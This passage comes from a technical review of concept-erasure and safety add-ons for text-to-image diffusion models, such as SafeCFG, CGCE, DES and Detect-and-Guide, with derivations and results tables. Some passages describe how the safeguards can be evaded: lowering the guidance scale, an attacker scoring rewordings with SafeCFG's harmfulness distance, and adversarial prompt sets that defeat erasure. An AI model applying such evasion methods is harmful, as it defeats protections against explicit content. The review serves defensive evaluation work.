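where μ is the average of those tokens and σ² measures how widely they scatter around it. In the earlier example, the adapter amounted to a matrix with rows (−2, 2) and (0.5, −0.5), whose squared entries add up to 8.5. For a concept with average (2, 2), Dμ is zero, so the second term vanishes. With σ² = 0.01, the average change is still 0.085. Training can remove the second term for chosen concepts, but D has to be large enough to erase the target, and that enlarges the first.

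The argument assumes that tokens scatter equally in all directions. If they vary mainly along a few directions, D can avoid those and do less harm than the formula predicts. The formula also does not cover SPM with its gate on, because the gate changes the strength from prompt to prompt.

The remedy is a trained gate that reads the text embedding inside the cross-attention layers. It first combines information across tokens, so that it can activate on "Bill" in "Bill Clinton" but not in "Bill Murray". It then gives each token a value between 0 and 1, which scales a low-rank correction to that token's key and value. All the cross-attention layers share the part of the gate that detects the concept.

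Lee and colleagues train with anchors that closely resemble the target, whereas SPM mostly picks distant ones. They also alternate between erasing the concept and searching for embeddings that revive it, much as Receler does, because a selective gate may otherwise fail to open for unfamiliar wordings.

When several modules are attached, Concept Pinpoint Eraser applies only the one with the highest gate value for each token. If the gates for three erased people give a token 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, it applies the first correction at 0.95 and ignores the others. Summing would apply all three corrections, and averaging would cut the first to about 0.32. Because only one module acts on each token, side effects do not add up within a token. Adding modules can still do some harm, because a new module can raise the highest gate value on a harmless word but cannot lower it.

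The project page from Lee and colleagues shows images made after they erased 100 artists' styles at once while preserving other concepts. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) notes that each concept still needs its own module, so the amount of training grows with the number of concepts.

### One adapter for a group of related concepts

*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) instead reduces the number of adapters. A language model sorts the targets into groups, such as macaws and bald eagles under "bird", and each group shares one adapter to save storage. The adapter is also designed to keep the model from getting worse at drawing people in general after many celebrities have been erased.

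The adapter resembles SPM's pair of vectors but uses a few directions instead of one. Tu and colleagues set the part that multiplies the input, the counterpart of v_reg, at right angles to the main directions of the group's general name, and then freeze it. In the two-dimensional example, v_reg = (1, −1) gives zero for the input (2, 2). If (2, 2) stands for "person", the adapter cannot change that layer's output for the word, whatever value v_sig takes.

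One test erased 64 concepts at once: 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts. The percentages are how often a classifier recognised the subject.

| Method | Erased celebrities (%) | Erased objects (%) | Nudity detections on I2P | Preserved celebrities (%) | Preserved objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.00 | 1.25 | 59 | 0.50 | 7.63 |
| MACE | 6.25 | 9.17 | 158 | 78.50 | 50.63 |
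| SPM | 10.00 | 65.00 | 639 | 78.50 | 63.50 |
| Shared adapters | 7.50 | 4.17 | 121 | 83.38 | 65.00 |

SPM seems to have done almost nothing to erase objects here, since the classifier recognised the objects it was meant to erase about as often as those it was meant to preserve. The 639 nudity detections are also hard to reconcile with the 85.3 per cent reduction that Lyu and colleagues reported for a single adapter. Combining 64 adapters may have weakened them, or Tu and colleagues may have run the nudity adapter without its special settings. They state that every method used its original settings, but their table lists 20 minutes of training for SPM, while Lyu and colleagues needed 1.2 GPU-hours for each concept. The result suggests that SPM may work poorly at this scale, but it is too uncertain to establish a limit.

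Sharing adapters within groups cut their storage from 28.5 to 7.11 megabytes with no visible drawback. The average recognition rate for erased concepts fell from 6.04 to 5.83 per cent.

The choice of frozen directions contributed less than the theory suggests. An ordinary adapter scored 25.19 on how well pictures matched general names such as "person". Freezing its input part at random values raised the score to 26.08, and using the calculated directions instead raised it to 26.21. Most of the benefit for general concepts came from restricting the adapter. The calculated directions helped more with preserved celebrities, raising their score from 81.12 to 83.38 per cent.

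The method works best when the targets fall into natural groups, a limitation Tu and colleagues acknowledge. Its last step trains a single set of weights to imitate all the adapters, so the result is an edited model. An operator cannot switch off one group's erasure or move it to another version of Stable Diffusion.

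## SafeCFG: a detector that turns guidance away from harmful prompts

SafeCFG trains only a detector, which sits between the text encoder and the U-Net, and adds nothing inside the U-Net. The detector takes the text embedding and outputs another of the same size, which replaces the empty prompt's embedding in classifier-free guidance. For a harmless prompt, the new embedding should have the same effect as the empty prompt, so that guidance works as usual. For a harmful prompt, it should reverse guidance and push the image away from what the user asked for.

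SafeCFG uses one detector for nudity, violence, illegal acts and the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso, whereas SPM and Receler need a separate module for each concept. Pan and colleagues called the detector the Harmful Guidance Redirector in December 2024. They renamed it Adaptive Harmful Feature Control in their May 2025 revision but kept the same training targets.

### A substitute for the empty prompt

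SafeCFG changes one term of the ordinary guidance rule:

guided prediction = ε(c) + s(ε(c) − ε(D(c)))

Here D(c) is the detector's output for the text embedding c. The U-Net still runs twice per step, once with c and once with D(c), while Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) needs three runs. D(c) depends only on the text, so the program can compute it once and reuse it at every step.

The detector is a transformer with two layers and 16 attention heads. Its attention layers pass information between all the prompt's tokens, so it can respond to combinations of words. For example, one of the paper's harmful prompts begins "Portrait of a woman with no clothes and raising hands", in which neither "no" nor "clothes" is suspicious alone. Such prompts are common in I2P, where Schramowski and colleagues found that only 1.5 per cent of prompts were toxic in their wording. A list of forbidden words would therefore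 miss most of them.

The detector's vectors have the same length as the text embedding, which is 768 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1,024 for version 2.1 and 2,048 for SDXL. Each model therefore needs its own detector.

SPM and Receler change the prediction for the prompt, ε(c). Pan and colleagues change the other prediction because they expect this to be easier to train and to weaken the match between picture and text less. Their argument works for clean prompts, for which nothing should change, but reversed guidance still weakens the match for harmful prompts because it pushes the picture away from the text.

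Many image programs let users replace the empty prompt with a negative prompt, which describes what they do not want to see. Schramowski and colleagues tried a fixed negative prompt that listed unwanted content, and the share of inappropriate pictures on I2P fell from 39 to 18 per cent. They objected that this approach always changes the picture substantially and prevents users from writing their own negative prompts. SafeCFG meets the first objection, at least for prompts that the detector treats as clean, because it computes a different substitute for the empty prompt from each user prompt. It does not meet the second, because D(c) takes the place of the user's negative prompt.

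### Deriving the two training targets

During training, the program knows whether each prompt is clean or harmful. For a clean prompt, guidance should stay as it was:

ε(c) − ε(D(c)) = ε(c) − ε(empty), so ε(D(c)) = ε(empty)

For a harmful prompt, the difference should keep its size but change its sign:

ε(c) − ε(D(c)) = −(ε(c) − ε(empty)), so ε(D(c)) = 2ε(c) − ε(empty)

SafeCFG feeds the detector's output, D(c), into the U-Net and trains the detector to minimize the squared distance between the resulting noise prediction, ε(D(c)), and the appropriate target. The U-Net's weights stay fixed.

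If the network predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for a harmful prompt, the target is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is farther from 0.2 than 0.5 is. The detector thus learns to exaggerate the harmful content, and guidance moves the picture away from the exaggerated version. SPM and Receler swap the two predictions, so their target is 2ε(empty) − ε(c), or −0.1 in this example.

Pan and colleagues also derive what these targets mean in terms of probability. With a perfect detector, guidance on a clean prompt favours images in proportion to

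p(image | c) × p(c | image)^s

which is the same as under ordinary guidance. For a harmful prompt, the second factor moves into the denominator:

p(image | c) / p(c | image)^s

By Bayes' rule, the expression equals p(image) / p(c | image)^(s − 1), up to a constant. When s is greater than 1, an image therefore becomes less probable the more clearly it matches the harmful prompt. ESD's training target is based on the same distribution, with an erasing strength η of s − 1, or 6.5 at s = 7.5.

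In the example, SafeCFG pushes the prediction less far than ESD does, even though ESD's usual η is only 1. An ESD model also runs with guidance, which amplifies what the model has learned. ESD lowers the prompt's prediction to −0.1. If the empty prompt's prediction stays at 0.2, guidance at s = 7.5 then gives −0.1 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.35, compared with −1.75 for SafeCFG at the same scale.

A real detector can only approximate these targets. It outputs a single embedding, D(c), which has to make the U-Net give the right prediction at every denoising step and for every partly finished image. There may be no embedding that does this, in which case training produces a compromise.

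The revised paper describes the guidance as dynamic. In its derivation, a factor β sets how strongly guidance reverses, depending on how harmful the prompt is. But the loss omits β and sets the same target for every harmful prompt, which amounts to fixing β at 1. The probability argument does the same. Training therefore doesn't require the detector to reverse guidance less strongly for mildly harmful prompts than for severe ones, though it may still do so.

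According to the ICLR 2026 paper *Safety-Guided Flow (SGF)*, recent negative-guidance methods rely on heuristics and do not clearly state when safety guidance is necessary. SafeCFG determines this for each prompt, based on labelled examples, but not for each denoising step, because its formula uses the same D(c) and s at every step.

### Reversed guidance in numbers

The table continues the example for a perfect detector, with 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for the user's prompt.

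| Guidance scale s | Prompt treated as clean | Prompt treated as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.40 | −0.40 |
| 7.5 | 2.75 | −1.75 |

At s = 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.5 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.75. If the detector classifies the prompt as harmful, the result is 0.5 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −1.75.

As with any negative guidance, the guidance scale s must exceed 1 to move the picture away from the harmful content. At s = 0, the formula multiplies the detector's contribution by zero, so the detector has no effect. Pan and colleagues confirm this in their comparison of scales, where the nudity rate at s = 0 is 11 per cent, the same as the unguided model's. SafeCFG therefore cannot protect a model that runs without guidance, and a user who controls the scale can weaken the protection by lowering it.

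If the detector mistakes a harmful prompt for a clean one, SafeCFG gives no protection. D(c) acts like the empty prompt, and the guided value is 2.75, the same as without a detector. Receler's eraser runs on every prompt, so it may still weaken the concept when the wording is unfamiliar.

When detection is neither perfect nor a complete miss, small differences in the prediction have large effects because guidance multiplies them by 7.5. If D(c) leads to a prediction of 0.5, the two terms in the bracket cancel and the result is 0.5, the same as without guidance. A prediction of 0.4 gives 1.25, which is well on the harmful side, and a prediction of 0.6 gives −0.25, which is below the empty prompt's value.

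False alarms are a serious problem for the same reason. If the detector wrongly flags "a cat" as harmful, guidance pushes the picture away from cats, and the user is likely to get something unrelated to the request.

Even when the detector correctly flags a prompt, reversed guidance also steers the image away from the prompt's harmless parts. For the woman with no clothes, it steers away from the portrait, the woman and the raised hands as well as the nudity. Pan and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that reversing the whole prompt gives poor control over what appears instead, and suggested that future work reverse only the harmful part. An unrelated picture may still be good enough for a service that would otherwise refuse the request.

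### Results for nudity, violence and illegal acts

Pan and colleagues tested the detector on I2P prompts for sexual content, illegal acts and violence. They used NudeNet for sexual content and Q16 for the other two categories. They measured the quality of clean pictures by FID on COCO-30k. All results in the table are for s = 7.5. RECE, like UCE, edits weights with a formula. SLD-Max is the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion.

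| Model or method | Nudity rate | Illegal acts | Violence | FID, clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 14.16 |
| ESD for nudity, η = 1 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 14.69 |
| UCE | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 16.59 |
| RECE | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 18.46 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 28.13 |
| SLD-Max | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 21.03 |
| SafeCFG on 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 14.60 |
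| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 16.81 |
| SafeCFG on 2.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 18.38 |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 14.82 |
| SafeCFG on SDXL | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 15.34 |

On version 1.4, SafeCFG cuts the nudity rate from 0.61 to 0.04 and raises the FID of clean pictures by only 0.44. For comparison, raising the unprotected model's guidance scale from 6 to 7.5 increases its FID by 1.27. On these captions, the detector behaves nearly as its clean target specifies.

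Most of the drop in nudity could come from removing guidance alone. The unprotected model's nudity rate is 0.11 without guidance, so 50 of the 57 percentage points may come from no longer amplifying the harmful prompt, and the other seven from actively pushing away from it. This split is rough because images generated without guidance are often less clear, and NudeNet may miss some nudity in them. But it suggests that a simpler module that only switched guidance off for harmful prompts could achieve much of the same reduction if it recognised the same prompts.

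Other methods beat SafeCFG in some categories. SLD-Max produces fewer pictures of illegal acts, 6 per cent against 10. On violence, SLD-Max matches SafeCFG at 14 per cent, and Selective Amnesia does better at 11 per cent. Both have a much higher (worse) FID, so SafeCFG's main advantage over them is the quality of its clean pictures.

FID may overstate even that advantage. When Schramowski and colleagues asked people to compare pictures from SLD-Max with those from the base model, people judged the SLD-Max picture to be as good or better in 64 per cent of cases, although SLD-Max had a higher (worse) FID. No comparable user study supports SafeCFG's scores.

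The scores listed for SLD are also somewhat doubtful. At all four of its settings, the figures for sexual content and violence match those published by Schramowski and colleagues, who counted a picture as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it, and counted only exposed genitalia as nudity. By that measure, the unmodified model scored 0.35 on the sexual prompts, not 0.61. If Pan and colleagues copied the figures, the table compares the results of two different tests.

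SLD-Max reduced inappropriate pictures on the sexual prompts by 83 per cent relative to its own baseline, while SafeCFG reduced nudity by 93 per cent. SafeCFG still did better, but a difference between 0.06 and 0.04 means little on its own. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that their classifiers produced false alarms about as often as the detections that remained with SLD-Max.

The detector for version 2.1 was the most thorough on violence and illegal acts, but it raised the FID by 1.57, over three times as much as on version 1.4. On SDXL the increase was 0.52. Pan and colleagues ran no competing methods on these two models, so the results show that the design also works on them, but not that it beats the alternatives.

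SafeCFG was safer at higher guidance scales, as expected from the formula. On version 1.4, the violence rate fell from 0.19 at s = 6 to 0.14 at 7.5 and 0.12 at 9, while the nudity rate fell only from 0.05 to 0.04.

### Painters' styles

The same detector also removes the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso. Pan and colleagues measured the effect with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two pictures look, and style loss, which compares textures and colour patterns. Both scores should be high for the erased painters and low for all others.

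| Method | LPIPS, Van Gogh | LPIPS, Picasso | LPIPS, other artists | Style loss, Van Gogh | Style loss, other artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 0.368 | 0.204 | 0.227 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| SLD, medium setting | 0.275 | 0.201 | 0.178 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| UCE | 0.298 | 0.218 | 0.204 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| RECE | 0.316 | 0.228 | 0.209 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| SafeCFG on 1.4 | 0.525 | 0.497 | 0.341 | 0.036 | 0.068 |
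| SafeCFG on SDXL | 0.568 | 0.510 | 0.329 | 0.042 | 0.010 |

SafeCFG changes the erased painters' pictures far more than any other method, but it also changes other artists' pictures the most. On version 1.4, its LPIPS for other artists is 0.341, compared with 0.178 to 0.227 for the other methods.

The detector is not clearly more selective, either. On version 1.4, it changes Van Gogh's pictures about 1.5 times as much as those of other artists. The ratio is 1.6 for ESD and about 1.5 for the medium setting of SLD. The detector does better on Picasso, where its ratio is nearly 1.5 and no other method exceeds 1.13. ESD's low ratio for Picasso is expected, because the version in this test was trained only to remove Van Gogh.

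SafeCFG on version 1.4 altered the other artists' styles more than Van Gogh's (style loss of 0.068 versus 0.036), though an eraser should alter its target more. The SDXL detector does not have this problem. Pan and colleagues suggest that the effect on other artists comes from removing several concepts at once, which may be true, but the effect on version 1.4 is larger than the slight one they describe.

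The LPIPS scores also reflect something other than the detector's effect, since the score for other artists is already 0.269 at s = 0, where the detector has no influence. This may be because the original pictures used a guidance scale of 7.5. If so, pictures by artists whom the detector treats as clean should become more like the originals as s rises, and match them at s = 7.5. Instead, the score for other artists rises steadily to 0.341, which suggests that the detector interferes with many of these prompts.

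One likely reason is that prompts naming different painters have similar text embeddings. A prompt ending "by Claude Monet" shares much of its wording with one ending "by Vincent van Gogh", and the detector was trained to reverse guidance on the second. SPM had the same problem with Mickey and Minnie Mouse, but its gate could apply a partial correction. With SafeCFG at s = 7.5, even a partial detector response to the painter's name can cancel most of the guidance.

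### The harmfulness distance

The detector's output can also be used to score the prompt. Pan and colleagues measured the distance between D(c) and the embedding of the empty prompt for 2,000 clean and 2,000 harmful prompts. The distance was around 0.9 for clean prompts and larger for harmful ones. A developer could set a threshold somewhat above 0.9 and use the detector as an ordinary prompt filter.

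The distance for clean prompts need not be zero, even though D(c) is supposed to act like the empty prompt, because the loss compares noise predictions rather than embeddings. D(c) can differ from the empty prompt's embedding as long as the U-Net predicts the same noise for both. Since the distance is a by-product of training, its typical values could differ in a detector for another model, which would need its own threshold.

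Pan and colleagues also treat the distance as a measure of how harmful a prompt is. Their histogram shows that harmful prompts as a group differ from clean ones, but not that a larger distance means a more harmful prompt. The target for a harmful prompt depends on how strongly the prompt changes the prediction, so a mildly harmful prompt with vivid wording might have a larger distance than a more harmful prompt with vague wording.

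If the distance measures harmfulness, it should rise with the percentage of inappropriate pictures a prompt leads to. Existing data would allow a direct check, because Schramowski and colleagues published an estimate of that percentage for each I2P prompt.

### Using the distance to edit a model

In a second stage, Pan and colleagues use the distance to train a safer model that doesn't need the detector. They start with two copies of the base model, one frozen and one trainable. For each prompt, they compute the distance and move the trainable copy away from the frozen copy's behaviour, making larger changes when the distance is larger. The result is an edited model, like those produced by ESD.

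They varied the erasing strength η and the number of training steps on version 1.4.

| η | Training steps | Nudity rate | Violence | FID, clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.61 | 0.46 | 14.16 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 17.46 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 22.49 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 18.95 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 25.00 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 19.16 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 24.11 |

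Raising η reduces nudity more than training for longer does, and it increases the FID much less. At 1,000 steps, raising η from 1 to 5 lowers the nudity rate by 33 points and raises the FID by 1.70. Doubling the steps at η = 1 lowers the nudity rate by 16 points and raises the FID by 5.03. Neither change has much effect on violence.

The main result comes from the model with η = 5 and 1,000 steps, which has a nudity rate of 0.09 and an FID of 19.16. It is worse than the detector on both measures, and its violence rate of 0.32 is more than twice the detector's 0.14. On version 2.1, the same settings lower the nudity rate from 0.36 to 0.11 and raise the FID from 16.81 to 21.12. Pan and colleagues concede that the edited models still produce lower-quality pictures than the original. These results support building SafeCFG as an add-on, since the same detector reduces the quality of clean pictures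 far less when the weights are unchanged.

The paper compares the edited model mainly with ESD at η = 3, which has a nudity rate of 0.12 and an FID of 19.74. The comparison is favourable but narrow, because ESD is the only competitor. RECE, which the paper compares with the detector but not with the edited model, has the same nudity rate as the edited model (0.09), lower rates for illegal acts (0.14 against 0.23) and violence (0.19 against 0.32), and a slightly better FID of 18.46.

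SafeCFG's headline figures for nudity and painters' styles come from different settings, and no tested setting achieves both. The LPIPS of 0.223 for other artists, about the same as ESD's, comes from the model with η = 3 and 1,000 steps, which has a nudity rate of 0.25. With η = 5, the nudity rate is 0.09, but the LPIPS for other artists is 0.271.

Pan and colleagues call the second stage unsupervised because it needs no labels for its training prompts. It does need the detector, though, and the detector's training data must be labelled first because its loss has different targets for clean and harmful prompts. The second stage receives this label information through the distance. A developer with a large unlabelled collection of prompts could still save work this way, but any mistakes in the detector's training labels would carry over to the edited model.

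### What the detector may have learned

The evidence for SafeCFG has a serious weakness because the training and test data come from the same sources. In the appendix to the 2025 revision, Pan and colleagues name I2P and COCO for both purposes and do not state that they kept some prompts aside for testing. If the detector was trained on the test prompts, its nudity rate of 0.04 partly reflects memorization. The detector is large enough to memorize a great deal, since on version 1.4 the query, key and value matrices of its two layers hold about 3.5 million weights, or some 750 for each of the 4,703 prompts in I2P.

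This also makes the comparison with other methods uneven. ESD and SLD need only a name or a list of terms, not I2P prompts, so the test measures how well they handle unfamiliar wording.

A second problem would arise if all the clean examples came from COCO and all the harmful ones from I2P, because the detector could do well by distinguishing captions from user prompts, without recognising harm. COCO captions are plain descriptions of photographs, such as "A young boy riding a skateboard across a parking lot." I2P prompts come from Lexica, a website that collects prompts written by Stable Diffusion users, and often read quite differently. A detector that relied on this difference would reverse guidance on many harmless user prompts. Keeping some prompts aside would not solve this problem, and the FID on COCO captions would not reveal it.

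The changes to other artists' pictures are consistent with this, since a request for a painting in a named artist's style resembles a typical user prompt more than a photo caption. But these requests also resemble the prompts for Van Gogh and Picasso, which could explain the changes equally well. Separating the two explanations would require testing the detector on harmless Lexica prompts that name no painter, and on harmful prompts written in the plain style of COCO.

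The labels may also be too broad. Schramowski and colleagues selected I2P prompts by searching for images similar to certain keywords, and they note that the prompts are not guaranteed to produce inappropriate content. The unmodified model produced such content in 39 per cent of its pictures. If every I2P prompt counted as harmful during training, the detector learned to reverse guidance on many prompts that usually lead to acceptable pictures. This would lower the measured rates of harm but also ruin legitimate requests, and the paper's tests would not detect that damage.

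Pan and colleagues report no test on prompts designed to evade the detector. Such a test matters more for SafeCFG than for most methods, because a prompt that the detector misses completely gets full ordinary guidance. Receler was trained adversarially and still failed on 31.2 per cent of one set of machine-found prompts for nudity, and SafeCFG has no such training. An attacker with a copy of the detector could also compute the harmfulness distance for thousands of rewordings and generate pictures only from those that score about 0.9, like a clean prompt.

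## Other detectors that read the prompt or the half-made image

SafeCFG reads the prompt and changes the guidance. Other add-ons change the text embedding or check the partly formed image for the unwanted concept.

### Correcting the text embedding

SteerDiff (2024), an early module, moves a prompt's embeddings away from unsafe concepts before the U-Net receives them. SAFREE, which needs no training, projects a prompt's tokens away from directions associated with unsafe words. Nguyen and Patel (2025), in *CGCE Classifier-Guided Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, argue that SAFREE can miss a prompt that is harmful only as a whole, because it assesses tokens by their closeness to those directions. Their module, CGCE, places a small classifier after the text encoder.

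The classifier receives the embeddings of the prompt and of a fixed text, such as "sexual, nudity, sex, porn, naked". A cross-attention layer compares every prompt token with every token of the fixed text. Each prompt token's importance depends on the highest attention weight it gives to any token of the fixed text. The classifier then combines the prompt tokens' results, weighted by importance, into a probability that the prompt contains the concept. If the probability is 0.5 or less, the prompt embedding goes to the image model unchanged.

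If the probability is above 0.5, the program edits the embedding. It computes the classifier's gradient to find the change to each number that would lower the probability fastest, then weights these changes by token importance so that "nude" changes more than "kitchen". It takes a step in the weighted direction, runs the classifier again, and repeats until the probability falls below the threshold or it reaches a step limit. For nudity, the edit is drastic because each step is as long as the embedding. With steps a tenth as long, prompts from Prompting4Debugging produced nudity in 20 per cent of pictures, compared with 4 per cent at full length.

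Language models generated the training data, which consists of 1,000 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the concept, such as a woman cooking and a nude woman cooking. Training takes about seven minutes. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, CGCE lowered the share of pictures in which NudeNet detected nudity from 36.4 to 4.6 per cent for I2P prompts and from 97.2 to 3.9 per cent for Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts.

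CGCE's classifier uses only the text encoder's output, so it works with any generator that has the same encoder. One classifier can be used for Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and the video model CogVideoX, although the developer has to choose a step size for each. On one set of nudity prompts, CGCE reduced the share of unsafe frames from 36.4 to 3.0 per cent for the larger CogVideoX model and from 59.9 to 6.5 per cent for HunyuanVideo. The 3.0 per cent could come from a few fully unsafe videos or from a few unsafe frames in many videos.

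CGCE's training labels are weaker for objects and styles than for nudity. The instructions for the "church" data require the safe prompt to omit that word. One example labels "A tall building with a bell tower" as safe and "A church with a bell tower" as unsafe. The classifier therefore learns to pass a description that could easily produce a church. The Van Gogh pairs also differ in whether they name the painter, so the "starry night" prompt that defeated SPM may well pass too. UnlearnDiff, which also partly defeated GLoCE, still recovered nudity against CGCE in 27 per cent of cases, Van Gogh's style in 24 per cent and churches in 16 per cent.

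### Retraining the text encoder instead

Distorting Embedding Space (DES) also acts on the text embedding, but it has no detector. It retrains the text encoder and leaves the image network unchanged (Ahn and Jung, *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, NeurIPS 2025).

For each unsafe training prompt, the method finds the safe prompt with the least similar embedding and subtracts the direction of the word "nudity" from that safe prompt's embedding. The encoder learns to give the unsafe prompt the resulting embedding. A second part of the loss keeps safe prompts near their original embeddings, and a third gives the word "nudity" the embedding of the empty prompt. The third part is meant to stop attacks such as Ring-A-Bell, which extract a nudity direction from the encoder and build prompts around it.

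Training on 6,911 pairs of prompts takes 90 seconds for Stable Diffusion's encoder, and generation takes no longer than before. On I2P, NudeNet's detections fell from 851 to 16, and 15 of those were feet, bellies or armpits. Across four sets of adversarial prompts, the average failure rate fell from 78.0 to 0.5 per cent on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and from 56.4 to 8.9 per cent on FLUX.1.

DES leaves the U-Net's weights intact but alters the text encoder. Every prompt passes through this encoder, and no check lets a harmless prompt keep its original embedding. Ahn and Jung suggest that SPM and Safe Latent Diffusion do poorly in their tests because both preserve the model's parameters. This can't be the full explanation, because DES also preserves all of the U-Net's parameters.

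*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of DES on harmless prompts using TIFA, which checks whether a picture contains the objects, numbers, colours and relations in its prompt. The TIFA score fell from 76.3 for the base model to 71.6 with DES, a relative drop of 6.2 per cent. On food prompts the drop was 13.0 per cent. But FID improved from 17.23 to 16.23.

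Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the embeddings of harmless prompts, which DES crowds together. The embeddings' average squared distance from the mean shrank by 20 per cent overall and by 32 per cent for food, which may make it harder for the U-Net to distinguish similar requests. The correlation across categories does not prove this, but when the researchers added terms to DES that preserve the spread of embeddings and the similarities between them, the TIFA score rose to 75.4. Their results show that most of the damage is avoidable, though an independent test would be useful because they were promoting the modified version.

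### What the text leaves undecided

A picture depends on both the prompt and the random noise that generation starts from, so the same prompt may produce a nude figure from one noise sample and a clothed one from another. Schramowski and colleagues found that even the I2P prompts produce acceptable pictures more often than not. A detector that reads only the prompt returns the same result each time that prompt is used, so it must either alter the acceptable pictures too or let the unacceptable ones through.

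A detector that reads the partly generated image can treat the two pictures differently. It also relies less on learning which words imply the concept. If the base model associates "starry night" with Van Gogh, that association will affect the image even if a text classifier hasn't learned it.

The drawback of reading the half-made image is that it is mostly noise early on. *Concept Corrector* (2025) checks for the concept only at chosen time steps, using either a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, or simpler detectors. The recommended steps are 40 and 20. Detect-and-Guide and Concept Removal Guidance instead use signals from the U-Net, which was trained on noisy images and can be read at every step.

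### Detect-and-Guide: finding the unsafe region

*Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-attention to find where a nude person is forming in the image, whatever the user wrote. It computes an attention map like the one used for Receler's mask, but during generation and for a separate embedding that stands for "nude person".

With the ordinary embedding of those words, the maps spread into the background and marked a cat. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the embedding using five unsafe and three safe images, with outlines from an automatic segmentation program, and kept the U-Net's weights fixed. Afterward, the map followed exposed skin closely and largely ignored cats and bare walls.

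A position with a value of at least 0.5 counts as unsafe. The program then applies negative guidance in and around the detected region, with a strength of

5 × (share of the picture that the region covers) × (a factor from 1 to 5 that rises with attention)

The strength is at most 5 × 0.2 × 5 = 5 for a figure that covers a fifth of the picture, and at most 0.5 for one that covers a fiftieth. Li and colleagues say that large figures need a higher strength. Without the area rule, the method removed 97 per cent of nudity detections instead of 92, but it changed harmless pictures much more.

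On 931 sexual prompts from I2P, with four pictures per prompt, Detect-and-Guide reduced NudeNet's detections of five kinds of exposed body part from 1,070 to 86. The strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion left 207, and ESD, which retrains the model's weights, left 63. Detect-and-Guide's pictures for ordinary captions matched the text better than ESD's. Detect-and-Guide was less successful on prompts from MMA-Diffusion, an attack that replaces the sensitive words in an explicit prompt but keeps its meaning. Detections fell from 2,732 to 612, while ESD left 60.

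The failure Li and colleagues describe involves nude pictures that the base model has memorised. Such a picture can take shape within the first five steps, and guidance after that is much less effective. The method has a warm-up period of five steps, like the one in Safe Latent Diffusion. It also skips any step at which the editable region covers at least 80 per cent of the picture, since a map that broad usually means no object has formed yet. This rule could also skip steps when the picture is a close-up of a body that fills the frame.

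The right timing may depend on the concept. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) varies the strength of suppression and the components it suppresses during generation. It reports that this removes concepts more strongly than constant suppression does and recovers most of the lost image quality.

### Concept Removal Guidance: measuring the concept at each step

Choi and colleagues use the U-Net's noise predictions instead of its attention. At each step, the program obtains a prediction for the user's prompt, one for the empty prompt, and one for a list of unwanted terms. It then computes

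score = |ε(c) − ε(empty)|² − |ε(c) − ε(unwanted)|²

The score is positive when the prompt's prediction is closer to the unwanted concept's prediction than to the empty prompt's. All three predictions depend on the current image, so the same prompt can score differently from one picture to the next.

The squared distances come from a probability argument. On average over pictures generated from the prompt, the score estimates how much more probable a picture is under the unwanted terms than under the empty prompt. The full version adds up weighted scores from earlier steps, so weak signs of the concept can accumulate, and gives the current step a separate weight, based on an estimate of the finished image.

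If the total is at or below a threshold, the program leaves the prediction alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that brings the total back to the threshold. Suppose the predictions for one entry are 0.2 for the empty prompt, 0.5 for the user's prompt and 0.6 for the unwanted concept. Ignoring earlier steps and weights, the total is 0.3² − 0.1² = 0.08. With a threshold of zero, the program lowers the user's prediction from 0.5 to 0.4, which is equally far from the other two. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply the correction by a factor greater than 1 because this removes the concept more reliably. A factor of 2 would lower the prediction to 0.3. The program still makes this larger correction only when the total is above the threshold.

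An earlier method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, also adjusts its strength at each step, but uses the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The odds are 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99, so a small error in p can change the correction elevenfold. In Concept Removal Guidance, the correction is proportional to how far the score exceeds the threshold.

On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the method reduced the share of nude pictures among images generated from Prompting4Debugging's prompts from 85.4 to 2.6 per cent. Negative guidance with the same terms at a fixed strength reduced it to 33.8 per cent. On Stable Diffusion 3, the method reduced the share from 67.5 to 6.0 per cent.

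Choi and colleagues also asked 30 people to identify painters' styles. They recognised Van Gogh in 83.7 per cent of the base model's pictures and 25.9 per cent after his style was removed, while recognition of four other painters stayed at about 80 per cent. GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh in only 10 per cent of the pictures after removal, so the automatic test made the erasure look more complete than people found it.

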